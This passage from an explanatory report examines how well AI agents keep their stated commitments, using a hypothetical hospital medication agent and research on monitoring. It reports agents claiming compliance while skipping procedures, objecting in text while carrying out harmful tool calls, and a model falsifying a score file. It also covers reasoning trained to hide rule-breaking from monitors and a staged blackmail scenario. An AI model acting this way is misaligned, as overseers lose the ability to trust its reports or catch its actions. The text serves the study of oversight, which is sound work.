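3. Challenge the agent's choice and record what it chooses now.

Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, rated the commitment in the first step from 1 to 5 and judged whether the final choice complied. The study used 96 test items from 12 regulated fields, with 5,760 runs in total.

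Every run scored 4 or 5 for commitment. With the persona and memories in place, the final choice still broke the rules in 6.2% of runs for GLM, 5.5% for DeepSeek and 2.9% for Gemma. Because every run expressed commitment, these percentages are also the rates at which the systems acted against what they said. For the same reason, the statements could not help anyone identify the runs that broke the rules.

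Removing the persona and memories raised Gemma's violation rate from 2.9% to 8.8% but made no measurable difference to GLM's or DeepSeek's. A hospital that tuned its instructions on one model therefore can't assume they will work on another. Switching between GLM and DeepSeek made no detectable difference to compliance, while switching between either of them and Gemma changed it by 2.5 to 3.3 percentage points. These differences are barely statistically significant, and Kang and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons.

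The study measured conduct by a multiple-choice answer, and an agent that picks the right option in a test might still skip a step in a live chart. The opening question was also so general that a strong answer was almost guaranteed. Asking the agent to name the exact step it would refuse to skip might have separated the runs better, but Kang and colleagues did not try this.

### Agreeing to a procedure and skipping it

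The gap can be much larger when a system has to follow a procedure with real tools. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) gave models 50 files to check, with one tool that opens a single file and another that handles all of them at once, and told them to open each file individually. Software logged every tool call, so Shin could subtract the rate at which the models complied from the rate at which they said they would.

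Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten default sessions but used the batch tool every time. None of the six models opened the files individually in any of the 60 default sessions, although they agreed to do so at least 90% of the time overall. Three other wordings changed the result considerably. The table shows the average share of files each model opened individually under each of these wordings.

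| Model | "Do NOT batch read" | "Deadline tomorrow" | "As a senior auditor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 70% | 60% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 48% | 62% |

An explicit ban on batch reading brought four of the six models to 90% or more. A deadline did the same for three of them, although it seems like a reason to take the shortcut.

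The default result of zero is weaker evidence of broken promises if the instruction to open files individually was easy to miss. Shin describes the default wording only as "check these files". The models' verbal agreement suggests that the instruction was there in some form, but it may have been much less prominent than in the other conditions. The study is also a single-author preprint, and its models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact percentages probably don't describe current systems.

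Differences between tasks are more informative:

| Procedure | Average compliance | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Open each file individually | 0% | 0% |
| Mask personal data before analysing it | 4% | 0–12% |
| Read three sources separately, then compare them | 20% | 0–100% |
| Report on each file before opening the next | 63% | 0–100% |
| Record a reason for each decision | 97% | 88–100% |

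Shin also took the batch tool away from three models. Compliance rose from zero to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini, but only to 24% for Llama, which is why the paper gives both 100% and an average of about 75%. In another test, a single correction during the session led to compliance in all 30 sessions. So these models could mostly follow the procedure but did not do so by default. The batch tool can't fully explain the failures, because the task with personal data had no such tool and the models still skipped the masking in 96% of sessions.

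### Whether a reader could tell

Shin makes a stronger claim as well: that no human or machine could ever detect this gap from the text alone. The argument rests on the *data processing inequality*, a basic result in information theory. Let *B* be whether the system complied, *Y* the text it produced, and *Z* a reader's verdict based only on that text. Then:

I(B; Z) ≤ I(B; Y)

*I* stands for mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality means that a reader can't get more information about the behaviour from the text than the text contains, but it doesn't determine how much that is.

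Suppose the medication agent must open 50 charts one at a time and then write a report, but opens them as required in only half of 100 sessions. If every report reads "I have read each chart", the text carries no information about compliance, and a reader judging whether the agent complied will be right about half the time. Now suppose 40 of the 50 honest reports mention a detail visible only in an individual chart, while 5 of the 50 false ones get such a detail right by luck. A reader who looks for these details will judge 85 of the 100 sessions correctly. The text now carries about 0.4 bits of the 1 bit needed to identify compliance in every session. The inequality holds in both cases.

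Shin's claim that the gap is undetectable also requires that compliant and non-compliant systems produce texts that look alike. The proof assumes this. It divides behaviour into a part that the text predicts and a remainder, defines the gap in terms of the remainder, and assumes that the remainder is statistically independent of the text. If compliance is a yes-or-no matter, this assumption holds in only two cases. Either the text predicts compliance perfectly, which would refute the claim, or the chance of compliance is the same for every text, which is what Shin set out to prove.

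Shin asked people who could not see the logs to sort 29 items into genuine, partial and false compliance. Nine raters hardly agreed, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.13, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The majority recognised none of the 15 compliant sessions. That is worse than guessing, so the raters may have been suspicious of almost everything, rather than unable to tell the texts apart.

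Six language models did the same task and averaged between 40% and 53%, with a best score of 60%. Shin compares this with the 33% expected from guessing at random among three labels. However, labeling every session compliant would have scored 52%, because 15 of the 29 were. These results don't establish how much information the texts carried.

The premise is plausible for short assurances given in advance, since a system can write "I will read each chart" whether or not it goes on to do so. A report written afterwards can be more informative if the reader can check its details. Shin's own benchmark plants errors in the files, and a report that lists them is decent evidence that something read the files, although the batch tool might also have found the errors.

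### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A system's text can also suggest that it did nothing when it did act. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on 108 clearly unethical workplace requests, such as setting a hiring filter to show only men. The models had 21 ordinary office tools, none of them harmful in itself. Bonás and colleagues ran every request in five languages, with and without various kinds of social pressure, and under two sets of system instructions, totalling 194,400 trials. A judge model, o4-mini, then read the request, the tool calls and the final text.

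In 16,822 trials, a model made a tool call with enough content to potentially change something. The judge decided that the model simply complied in 86.2% of these. In another 8.57% (about 1,440 cases, or 0.7% of all trials), the text contained a refusal or an ethical objection, but the tool call carried out the harmful request. In one case, Qwen3-14B tried to pay a bribe while objecting that it was illegal.

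The rate varied widely between models, from none of DeepSeek-V3.2's 34 such tool calls to 50.4% of Llama-4-Scout's. It was 37.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, which alone produced about two fifths of all the cases. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no substantive tool calls in response to the harmful requests, so they had no rate. Gemini, at least, could use the tools, since it completed all 110 of its legitimate comparison tasks.

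These calls were often more than empty gestures. When Bonás and colleagues replayed them in a simulated company, 69% changed its records or settings.

The exact rate is less certain than the existence of the problem. One author labelled 83 Portuguese cases by hand and found that only two thirds of those the judge had classed as refuse-and-act belonged in that category. The judge also missed some cases that did belong. Correcting for both kinds of error gives an estimate of 12.9% (interval 4.9% to 24.1%), assuming the judge makes the same errors in every language. Two other judge models found the pattern at rates similar to o4-mini's in a shared sample, but different judges can make the same mistakes.

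The final text normally comes after the tool calls, so some of these "refusals" may be objections that the model wrote after it had already acted. Such a text is a misleading report more than a broken statement of intent. The distinction makes little difference to a nurse who sees only the text, since she would assume either way that nothing had happened.

Telling the models to evaluate requests carefully and refuse unethical ones cut harmful actions from 13.6% of trials to 2.8%. Even with those instructions, Llama-3.1-8B acted harmfully in 40.2% of Hindi trials, compared with 1.2% of English ones. A hospital that tested an agent only in English could therefore miss most of its failures.

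### When keeping an announcement costs something

Unlike these experiments, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offered models a reward for breaking their word. It used six standard games from game theory and nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which now have successors. The prompt gave a model the rules, what it had "publicly announced" it would do, and what the other players had announced. The model then chose its move in private. On average, models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

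One of the games is about fishing. Three people share a lake, and each catches between zero and five fish. They keep what they catch unless the total is more than nine, in which case the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. Suppose the model has announced that it will catch two fish, and the other two players have announced four each. If they keep to that, the possible outcomes are:

| Model's catch | Total | Model gets | Each of the others gets |
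|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 (as announced) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 to 5 | 11 to 13 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping the announcement here ruins everyone, while catching one fish is better for all three. Shi and colleagues call this a win-win deviation.

In other games, a player who departs from its announcement hurts the others. For instance, three players each have five tokens and can put any number into a shared pool, which grows by half and is then split equally. If all three announce five and keep to it, each ends up with 7.5. If one secretly contributes nothing, that player ends up with 10 and the others with 5 each. Across all the games, about 29% of scenarios ended in a win-win deviation, about 16% in one that helped the model but hurt the group, and about 12% in one that brought the model no gain.

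Much of this may not have been promise-breaking. The researchers assigned the announcements to the models. The prompt also told the models to maximise their payout, so a model that dropped its announcement for a better payout was following its instructions. On Searle's account, a promise requires the speaker to undertake an obligation, and nobody here had done so.

A player that ignored its own announcements would deviate from them in 66.7% of scenarios on average, compared with the 56.6% observed. Each possible announcement came up equally often, so such a player would match its announcement half the time in games with two options and a sixth of the time in games with six. GPT-5-mini deviated in exactly 66.7% of scenarios, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash were close to that rate. The other six models deviated less often, which suggests that the announcement had some influence on them.

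The experiment by Shi and colleagues gives evidence that when a prompt contains both a commitment and a goal that conflicts with it, models often drop the commitment to pursue the goal. The medication agent's goal of clearing overdue prescriptions would create the same conflict with the pharmacist rule. Shi and colleagues also argue that models willing to drop assigned commitments would probably drop their own. They may be right, but the experiment offers stronger evidence for the first point than for this one. People often feel more bound by their own promises than by commitments assigned to them, and models could be either more or less likely to keep their own.

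Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 rate the models' explanations for 20,428 deviations from what they had announced. About 54% of the explanations did not acknowledge any change. The share ranged from 21% for Qwen3-235B to 89% for GPT-5-nano, and was above half for only four of the nine models. The prompt asked for "brief reasoning", so an explanation that omits the announcement is weak evidence that the announcement played no part in the choice.

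### Comparing the rates

Llama 3.3 70B took part in three of the four studies. It failed to open files individually in all ten of Shin's default sessions, departed from its announcement in 59% of the game scenarios, and refused while acting in 9% of its substantive tool calls in Lumen-bench. These figures can't all be measures of one general reliability. They are shares of different things:

| Study | What counted as the statement | What counted as the conduct | What the rate is a share of |
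|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | A general commitment to policy | A multiple-choice answer after a challenge | All runs with a clear answer |
| Shin | Agreement to a procedure | Logged tool calls | All sessions, as a difference between two rates |
| Bonás and colleagues | A refusal or objection in the final text | Harmful tool calls | Only trials with a substantive tool call |
| Shi and colleagues | An announcement that researchers assigned | A private move in a game | All scenarios |

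Differences in tools and instructions between studies could explain why models appear to break announcements ten times as often as they break workplace rules. Comparisons within a study are much safer, because the researchers changed one thing and kept the rest the same. For example, they tested the same model with and without the batch tool, and the same persona on two different models. In each case, the rate changed a lot for some models and hardly at all for others. A hospital could therefore learn little from a vendor's single figure for how often its agent does what it says it will do, unless the vendor had measured it with similar tools and instructions.

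### Why words and actions come apart

The games show the effect of incentives most clearly. Social pressure may work similarly, but its effects in Lumen-bench were modest. Under the neutral instructions, claiming that someone had already approved the request raised the rate of harmful actions from 12.3% to 15.1%, while saying that colleagues did the same thing lowered it to 10.7%.

*Forgetting* may also explain why a system doesn't do what it said it would. An instruction can lose its influence in a long input, and a new session may not contain it. Shin found that compliance was 26% when the instruction appeared only in a tool's description and 65% when it appeared in several places. This is consistent with forgetting, although repeating an instruction also makes it clearer that the user means it. Forgetting is a poor explanation when a model agrees to open files individually and then immediately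 opens them in a batch call.

*Convenience* explains those cases better. It requires only that training has made short routes to an answer more likely, not that the model has anything like laziness. Compliance jumped when the batch tool was no longer available, which is good evidence for this explanation, at least for two of the three models.

Shin's preferred explanation is that training rewards models for what they write without taking into account what they do. People who rate a model's replies may see "I have read each file" but not the model's tool calls, so the statement earns the same reward whether it is true or false. Shin compares this with a 1991 finding by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom that workers put their effort into the tasks their employer can measure. The differences between tasks fit this explanation, since raters can see in the text whether a model recorded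 a reason, but usually can't see the order in which it masked and analysed data. But Shin did not examine how any of the models were trained, and the tasks differ in other ways too.

Shin also offers a proof that such training makes the gap inevitable, but it doesn't show that. If the reward ignores actions, a system that follows the procedure and one that skips it can earn the same reward with the same text. The reward then favors neither, so something else, such as convenience, must determine whether the system follows the procedure. Developers also now train agents on the results of their tool use, which the proof doesn't cover. Rewarding results may not fix the problem, however, because a batch call that produces the same result as 50 separate calls earns the same reward in fewer steps. The reward would have to depend on whether the system followed the procedure.

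A system may sometimes fail to act on information it has. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had one open model, gpt-oss-20b, find its way through a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. They estimated the model's beliefs about its position from its internal activity, and its preferences among positions from its moves. They calculated how much worse each move was than the best one available given those beliefs and preferences. The average shortfall was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it reasoned first, where 0 would mean that it always took the best move. In three cases the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but still moved towards it.

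This is a toy setting, and the estimated preferences predicted only 45% of new moves after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Still, something similar could happen on a ward, where an agent might state the pharmacist rule correctly when asked but not apply it to the order it is handling.

The right fix depends on the likely cause. The hospital can drop a target that conflicts with the rule, repeat the rule beside each order, or remove a tool that edits many orders at once. It can't change what the vendor rewards in training, but it can ask whether the vendor scores the agent's actions as well as its replies. The staff could try each change on the same invented charts and count the unsigned dose edits in the action log.

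## Checking intent by reading a system's reasoning and internal states

An action log can show that the medication agent changed a dose without approval, but only afterwards. The hospital would rather know beforehand whether the agent intends to wait for the pharmacist. Nobody can directly observe a person's intent. In the English murder case *R v Moloney*, the trial judge told the jury that "you cannot take the top of a man's head off" to see his intent, so they had to infer it from what he did and said. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) quotes this and points out that people can look inside an algorithm. To check its intent that way, they would still need to know what to look for.

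### What there would be to find

Ashton bases his definitions on criminal law, so that a developer's meaning of intent has some chance of matching a court's. An agent *D* directly intends a result *x* through an action *a* if it meets four conditions. As in Beckers's definition of responsibility, *P* is the agent's own estimate.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Free agency | *D* could have done something else | There is an available *a′* ≠ *a* |
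| Knowledge | *D* can observe or infer the result | *D* can tell whether *X* = *x* |
| Foreseeable causality | *D* estimates that the action can cause the result | P(*a* causes *x*) > 0 |
| Aim | *D* aims at the result, or had an alternative less likely to cause it | *D* aims at *x*, or P(*a′* causes *x*) < P(*a* causes *x*) for some *a′* |

An intended result can be unpleasant or unlikely. An assassin who fires from a great distance and expects to miss still intends to kill.

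Suppose the medication agent halves the interval between doses, which doubles the patient's daily amount. The agent could have paged the pharmacist, and it can read the daily amount in the chart. If it worked out that the amount would double, it also meets the third condition. But if it treats only the number in the dose field as "the dose", it may not have foreseen the doubling. In that case it did not intend the result, although the vendor may have been negligent.

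The second half of the aim condition is too broad. A patient might badly need a blood thinner that carries a 2% risk of bleeding, which is higher than the risk without it. By this test, an agent that recommends the drug would count as directly intending the bleeding. Ashton defends the condition by arguing that courts infer aims from actions in much this way, because they can't see inside the accused. When people can see inside an AI system, that reasoning favors dropping the condition and looking for the aim itself.

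The promise to the nurse concerns a later act, which Ashton defines separately as ulterior intent. At time *t₁*, an agent intends a future result if it foresees a situation *s* at a later time *t₂* in which it would intend that result through action *a*, and if it is already committed to doing *a* should *s* arise. Here *s* is an edit that no pharmacist has signed, and *a* is to wait. Ashton suggests that commitment might be easier to prove in an algorithm than in a person if the algorithm stops learning once it is in use. This helps less with a language model, because its behavior depends on its input as well as its fixed parameters, and nobody knows in advance what a doctor will type.

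These definitions suggest three tests for an inner state that deserves to be called an intention to wait:

- It represents the future act. Something in the system stands for waiting for the pharmacist.
- It changes the act when altered. If researchers remove or replace it, the agent does something else. Otherwise it may be a by-product with no influence.
- It persists across situations. It is there when the nurse asks, and still there when the doctor demands a quick change.

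The last test poses a problem for language models because their internal activity exists only while they process text and is lost between sessions unless the software stores it. An intention could persist only if the parameters or some saved text recreated it each time. A state that passed all three tests would still lack the intrinsic intentionality that Keshet requires for moral agency, but the hospital could learn a good deal from it about what the agent was going to do.

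### Reading the chain of thought

The easiest way to check a model's intent is to read the text it writes before it acts. A monitor, which can be a person or another model, reads this chain of thought and raises an alarm if it finds a plan to break a rule. If the medication agent writes that the pharmacist is slow and that it will change the interval instead, the staff can stop the edit.

A standard transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, or processing stages, before it produces each word. If a task needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. A long plan is therefore likely to leave traces in the model's written reasoning, while a short one may leave none. In the experiments with planted hints, models left out influences that were simple to use, which fits this pattern.

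Training can make this method unreliable. Suppose the vendor rewards the agent with 1 point for each prescription it clears and deducts 2 points whenever its chain of thought mentions skipping the pharmacist. An agent that waits for the pharmacist and clears nothing that shift scores 0. An agent that clears one prescription by skipping the pharmacist scores −1 if it mentions this in its chain of thought and 1 if it doesn't. Training will therefore favour an agent that still skips the pharmacist but no longer reveals it in its chain of thought. Developers who want an informative chain of thought thus have a reason not to penalise what they read in it, even when they dislike it. According to Gizmodo, a 2025 paper with several OpenAI researchers among its co-authors described this kind of monitoring as valuable but "fragile".

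OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, states that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what its chain of thought contains and is less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI as finding the drop in monitorability at most output lengths. Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI pushed it to.

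OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from such adversarial tests, and reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. But a model whose reasoning is harder to read can look better behaved than it is. Suppose that an older and a newer model each plan to break a rule in 10 of 1,000 sessions. If the older model writes the plan down 80% of the time and the newer one 40%, a monitor can find 8 of the older model's plans but only 4 of the newer one's, even though both models behave the same way. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. To the extent that those flags came from reading chains of thought, some of the drop may be misbehaviour that the monitor could no longer see.

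The 9 September revision of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges part of this problem. It says that OpenAI measures a model's reasoning about how it will be graded only where the model writes that reasoning down, and that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

Future models may have less need to write out their reasoning. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, which send activity through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more computation before each word. The safety experts who objected feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps at all. They did not necessarily think that Astra itself had become harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, called for an industry standard on monitorability. His concern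 seems justified, because the main reason to expect a model's plans to appear in its text is that it needs the text to carry them out.

### Asking the system about itself

The nurse could also ask the agent what it intends, but the agent could convincingly describe an intention it doesn't have, because models learn from text in which people describe their intentions all the time. To find out whether a self-report depends on the state it describes, researchers need another way to know the state, such as putting it in the model themselves.

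Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with nine of Anthropic's Claude models:

1. He recorded the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute, just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about bread". He then subtracted the average for many other words. The resulting list of numbers, or vector, represents bread.
2. He told the model that researchers might have injected a thought into its processing, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.
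3. In some trials, he added the vector to the model's activations while it read the question and answered.
4. He counted a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then identified it correctly.

Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injected thought in about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and injection strength. Without an injection, the production models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials. The true rate of false reports could still be as high as about 3%, but a "yes" is clearly informative, much more so than a "no". If researchers inject a thought in 100 of 200 trials, the model will answer "no" in about 80 of those and in nearly all of the other 100, so about 44% of its "no" answers will be wrong. If self-reports about plans were equally unreliable, the nurse would learn very little from "I have no plan to change the dose".

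Lindsey ruled out some mundane explanations. The same vectors did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions, so the injection was not just making the model more likely to answer "yes" to anything. The model also still detected 18% of injections when he let it talk about any concept if it detected nothing, so it was not reporting detections just to bring up the injected concept, such as bread. The result does depend on telling the model what to look for. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 trials suggested introspection.

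Another of his experiments bears more directly on intention. He gave the model an unrelated sentence, asked which word came to mind, and forced its reply to be "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model normally answered that it was an accident. But if he injected the bread vector into its activations from before the forced reply, it often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for having thought of it. Injecting the vector afterwards did not have this effect. So the answer depended partly on a record of what the model had been about to say, and someone who tampered with that record could get the model to claim an intention it never had.

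Whether this is introspection depends on the definition. Lindsey requires that a report be accurate, that it depend causally on the state it describes, that the model not get it by reading its own output, and that the model internally represent being in that state. He did not show the last of these directly. A simple mechanism that detects unusual activity could explain how the model notices an injection, and he warns that the rest of its description may be invented. Song and colleagues require a report to be more reliable than anything an outsider could work out with the same resources or fewer. That standard is useful for the hospital, which has no reason to ask the agent if an engineer can learn as much from the logs.

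Replications suggest the ability is narrower in one respect. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the detection experiment with large open models. The models could detect that something was wrong even when they couldn't reliably identify what it was, and they often made up an answer. A medication agent with this ability might report that something was odd about its processing but be wrong about what it was.

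Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a more favourable result. When researchers injected a pattern for "lightning", Claude reported a thought about lightning, and the same happened with many other concepts. The two results may not conflict, since the models and patterns differed. Anthropic chose patterns that make a model more likely to output a particular word, which probably makes the word easier for it to name.

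Fenoglio regards even accurate self-reports as effects of a system's internal states, not as commitments. He also thinks researchers disagree over what introspection requires because they are applying a concept from human practice to systems outside that practice. Even if he is right, the nurse could use an accurate self-report as evidence, as she uses a thermometer reading.

### A probe for deception

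Researchers can also skip the text and read the activations directly. The simplest tool is a linear probe, a small formula that they train to separate two kinds of activity. For deception, they collect examples in which a model answers honestly and examples in which it deceives, and record the activations for each. A standard statistical procedure then finds a weight for each activation so that deceptive examples get high scores and honest ones get low scores:

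score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

probability of deception = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

The *h*s are the activations, the *w*s are their weights, and *b* is a constant. Suppose a model had only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and *b* was −1. The score would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a probability of about 82%. Real models have thousands of activations in each layer.

Researchers evaluate the probe on examples held back from training. They often report the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, where 50% means guessing and 100% means perfect separation. A probe can do very well on this measure and still be useless on a ward, because deception there may be rare.

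Suppose the medication agent handles 10,000 orders and makes deceptive statements about 10 of them. The probe flags 90% of the deceptive cases and 1% of the honest ones.

| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 9 | about 100 | about 109 |

Only about 8% of the alarms are real. For half of them to be real, the probe would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.09% of honest cases. The staff could raise the alarm threshold, but they would then miss more deceptive cases. An 8% chance of deception might still justify a second look at an order, but it wouldn't justify accusing the vendor. Nurses who see 11 false alarms for every real one may also start to ignore the alarms.

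It is already practical to read a model's activations in everyday use. OpenAI added classifiers to GPT-5.6's safeguards that use the model's activations to detect people misusing it for cyberattacks. Detecting whether the model itself is insincere is a different task, and examples of insincerity are much harder to find than examples of misuse.

### Words a model is ready to say

A probe finds only what its designers trained it to find. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a more open-ended tool developed at Anthropic, the Jacobian lens. It translates a model's activations into a list of words the model is ready to output, whether or not it goes on to output them.

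The lens is based on how small changes spread through the network. If *h(t)* is the activity in a given layer at word *t*, and *h_final(t′)* is the activity in the last layer at the same word or a later one, the researchers compute:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

This is the average effect that a small change in the earlier layer has on the final layer, over all such pairs of words in 1,000 texts. Averaging picks out activity that generally disposes the model to say a word, rather than activity that happens to lead to that word in one text. To read a new activation, the researchers multiply it by *J* and apply the model's last step, which turns final activations into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The readout is the list of words with the highest scores.

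Some readouts pass the first two tests for an intention. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, the lens shows the planned rhyme at the start of the line, and Anthropic reports that the whole line changes if researchers swap in another word. So the pattern represents a future act and guides it. But it only has to last for one line, much less time than the agent's promise, which has to hold from the morning until the middle of the night.

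The lens has also detected things that would matter on a hospital ward. When a user mentioned taking a dangerous dose of medication, apparently without realising the danger, the lens showed "WARNING" and "dangerous" while the model was still reading the message. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values.

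However, a word in the readout doesn't show that the model plans to act on it. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails about an executive's affair in a staged scenario, "leverage" and "blackmail" appeared. The model threatened blackmail only after researchers had suppressed its recognition that the scenario was fake, and even then only sometimes. A nurse who reads a threatening letter also thinks of blackmail without planning it. The lens also mostly finds single words, so it probably wouldn't show the whole of a plan like "wait for a pharmacist unless the system is down". If "wait" and "pharmacist" both appeared, the staff still couldn't tell whether the agent was going to wait for the pharmacist or had concluded that it couldn't wait.

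Not finding a suspicious word is even weaker evidence. The patterns that the lens reads account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed the most active ones, the model still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in passages, but it lost almost all of its ability to reason in several steps. Changing a dose order could be so routine for the medication agent that it hardly involves these patterns.

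Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the readout. Removing the internal patterns corresponding to those words largely undid the improvement. This is decent evidence that patterns related to moral language can influence conduct. But developers could presumably train a model so that reassuring words appear in the readout, which would make it less useful as a check, much as penalties on the chain of thought make that less useful.

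Anthropic developed the method and applied it mostly to its own models, so independent replication matters. It has published code and a demonstration on open-weight models, which lets outsiders test the method. A hospital that uses a closed model would need the vendor to run the lens.

### Where known cases of insincerity come from

To test a detector of insincerity, researchers need cases in which they know that a system was insincere. They can't identify these cases from outcomes alone. If the medication agent promises to wait and later changes a dose, it may have been insincere when it made the promise, or the promise may no longer have been in its input when it changed the dose. A kept promise doesn't prove sincerity either, since the agent might have tried to change the dose and been blocked by the hospital's signature check.

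Researchers therefore usually build the cases themselves, for example by instructing a model to lie or training one to have a hidden fault. Anthropic's researchers used a model that wrote subtly sabotaged code because of how colleagues had trained it. Even on ordinary requests, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "deliberately" at the start of the model's answers, and it showed nothing similar for an unmodified model. This is a useful check on the method, but the training may have left stronger traces than an accidental fault would. Similarly, a probe trained on instructed lies may detect the instruction or the role-playing, and miss a model that makes a false promise because raters liked reassuring answers.

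Lie detectors for people have a similar weakness. Volunteers who lie about a pretend theft in a laboratory have little to lose and may react differently from a suspect facing prison. Investigators sometimes get a later confession from a suspect that they can check against other evidence, whereas a model's confession is more generated text.

The Opus 4.6 audit is more convincing because nobody had built the fault into the model. The edited file proved that the model had falsified the score, so the researchers could compare the readout with what it did. But what "manipulation" meant in the readout is still a matter of interpretation. Cases like this are probably the best available, and developers could collect many more from audits.

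A method that can't prove insincerity can still help people find faults. Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2023), in *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents*, treat interpretability as a debugging tool and argue that how much of it a system needs depends on the system's design and purpose. If "fake" appears while the medication agent fills in a laboratory value, a pharmacist can compare the value with the original result, even without knowing what the word meant inside the model.

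### When several methods agree

Someone might reply that the hospital doesn't need a perfect method, because several imperfect ones can agree. Doctors make diagnoses this way, from a symptom, a blood test and a scan that could each mislead. Suppose that 1% of an agent's assurances are insincere, and that a chain-of-thought monitor, a self-report and a probe each flag 80% of insincere assurances and 10% of sincere ones. Each alarm then makes insincerity 8 times more likely relative to sincerity:

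- After one alarm, the odds are 8 to 99, or about 7%.
- After three independent alarms, they are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 to 99, or about 84%.

The reply is right but incomplete, because the second figure holds only if the methods make their errors independently. Among sincere assurances, a false alarm from one method must not make a false alarm from another more likely, and the same must hold for missed cases among insincere ones. If the three methods always make the same mistakes, three alarms provide no more evidence than one, and the chance stays at about 7%.

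Different ways of checking intent are likely to make some of the same mistakes. The same model generates the chain of thought and the self-report, and its training may have made both reassuring. If researchers label a probe's training examples by reading chains of thought, the probe will learn to miss whatever the chains of thought leave out. The Jacobian lens detects what a model is ready to put into words, so, like self-report, it probably misses processing that never reaches that stage.

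Developers can measure part of this overlap. If three methods each miss 20% of known cases, and their misses are independent, all three should miss the same case about 8 times in 1,000. If that happens 100 times in 1,000, the methods tend to miss the same cases, and the hospital should treat their agreement as much weaker evidence. But the known cases would again mostly be ones researchers had built, so the methods might look independent in testing and still miss the same cases on a real ward.

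## Checking conduct by testing, proof and enforcement

The hospital could also check only what the medication agent does, regardless of what it intends. It can run the agent on many charts and count how often the agent breaks the pharmacist rule. It can also try to prove that the agent's program never chooses to break the rule, or add software that blocks forbidden actions.

### What a clean test record supports

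Suppose the agent handles 300 invented charts and never changes a dose without approval. Its true breach rate could still be above zero, and a short calculation shows how high it might be. Let *p* be the chance of a breach on any one chart. If the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which such a record would be only 5% likely:

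(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 / n

The last line follows because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. With 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the breach rate is 1%, meaning that an agent with a rate of 1% or more would have no breaches in 300 runs at most about 5% of the time. On a ward that handles 10,000 orders a year, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 100 unsigned changes a year.

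Stronger claims need far more runs. The hospital would need 3,000 clean runs to support "below one in a thousand" and about three million to support "below one in a million". A single breach also raises the number of runs needed. The hospital would then need about 475 runs in total, with no second breach, to support "below 1%".

### Aviation's targets

Aviation regulators also use failure rates. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on aircraft system safety, *AC 25.1309-1B*, covers how to calculate the average probability of a failure per flight hour. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) say the best-known target for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. They add that this target excluded software faults, and argue that software should not be exempt when engineers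 quantify every other risk.

Even if it met this target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems. But by the rule of three, showing by testing alone that a system meets the target would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would cut this to 340 years.

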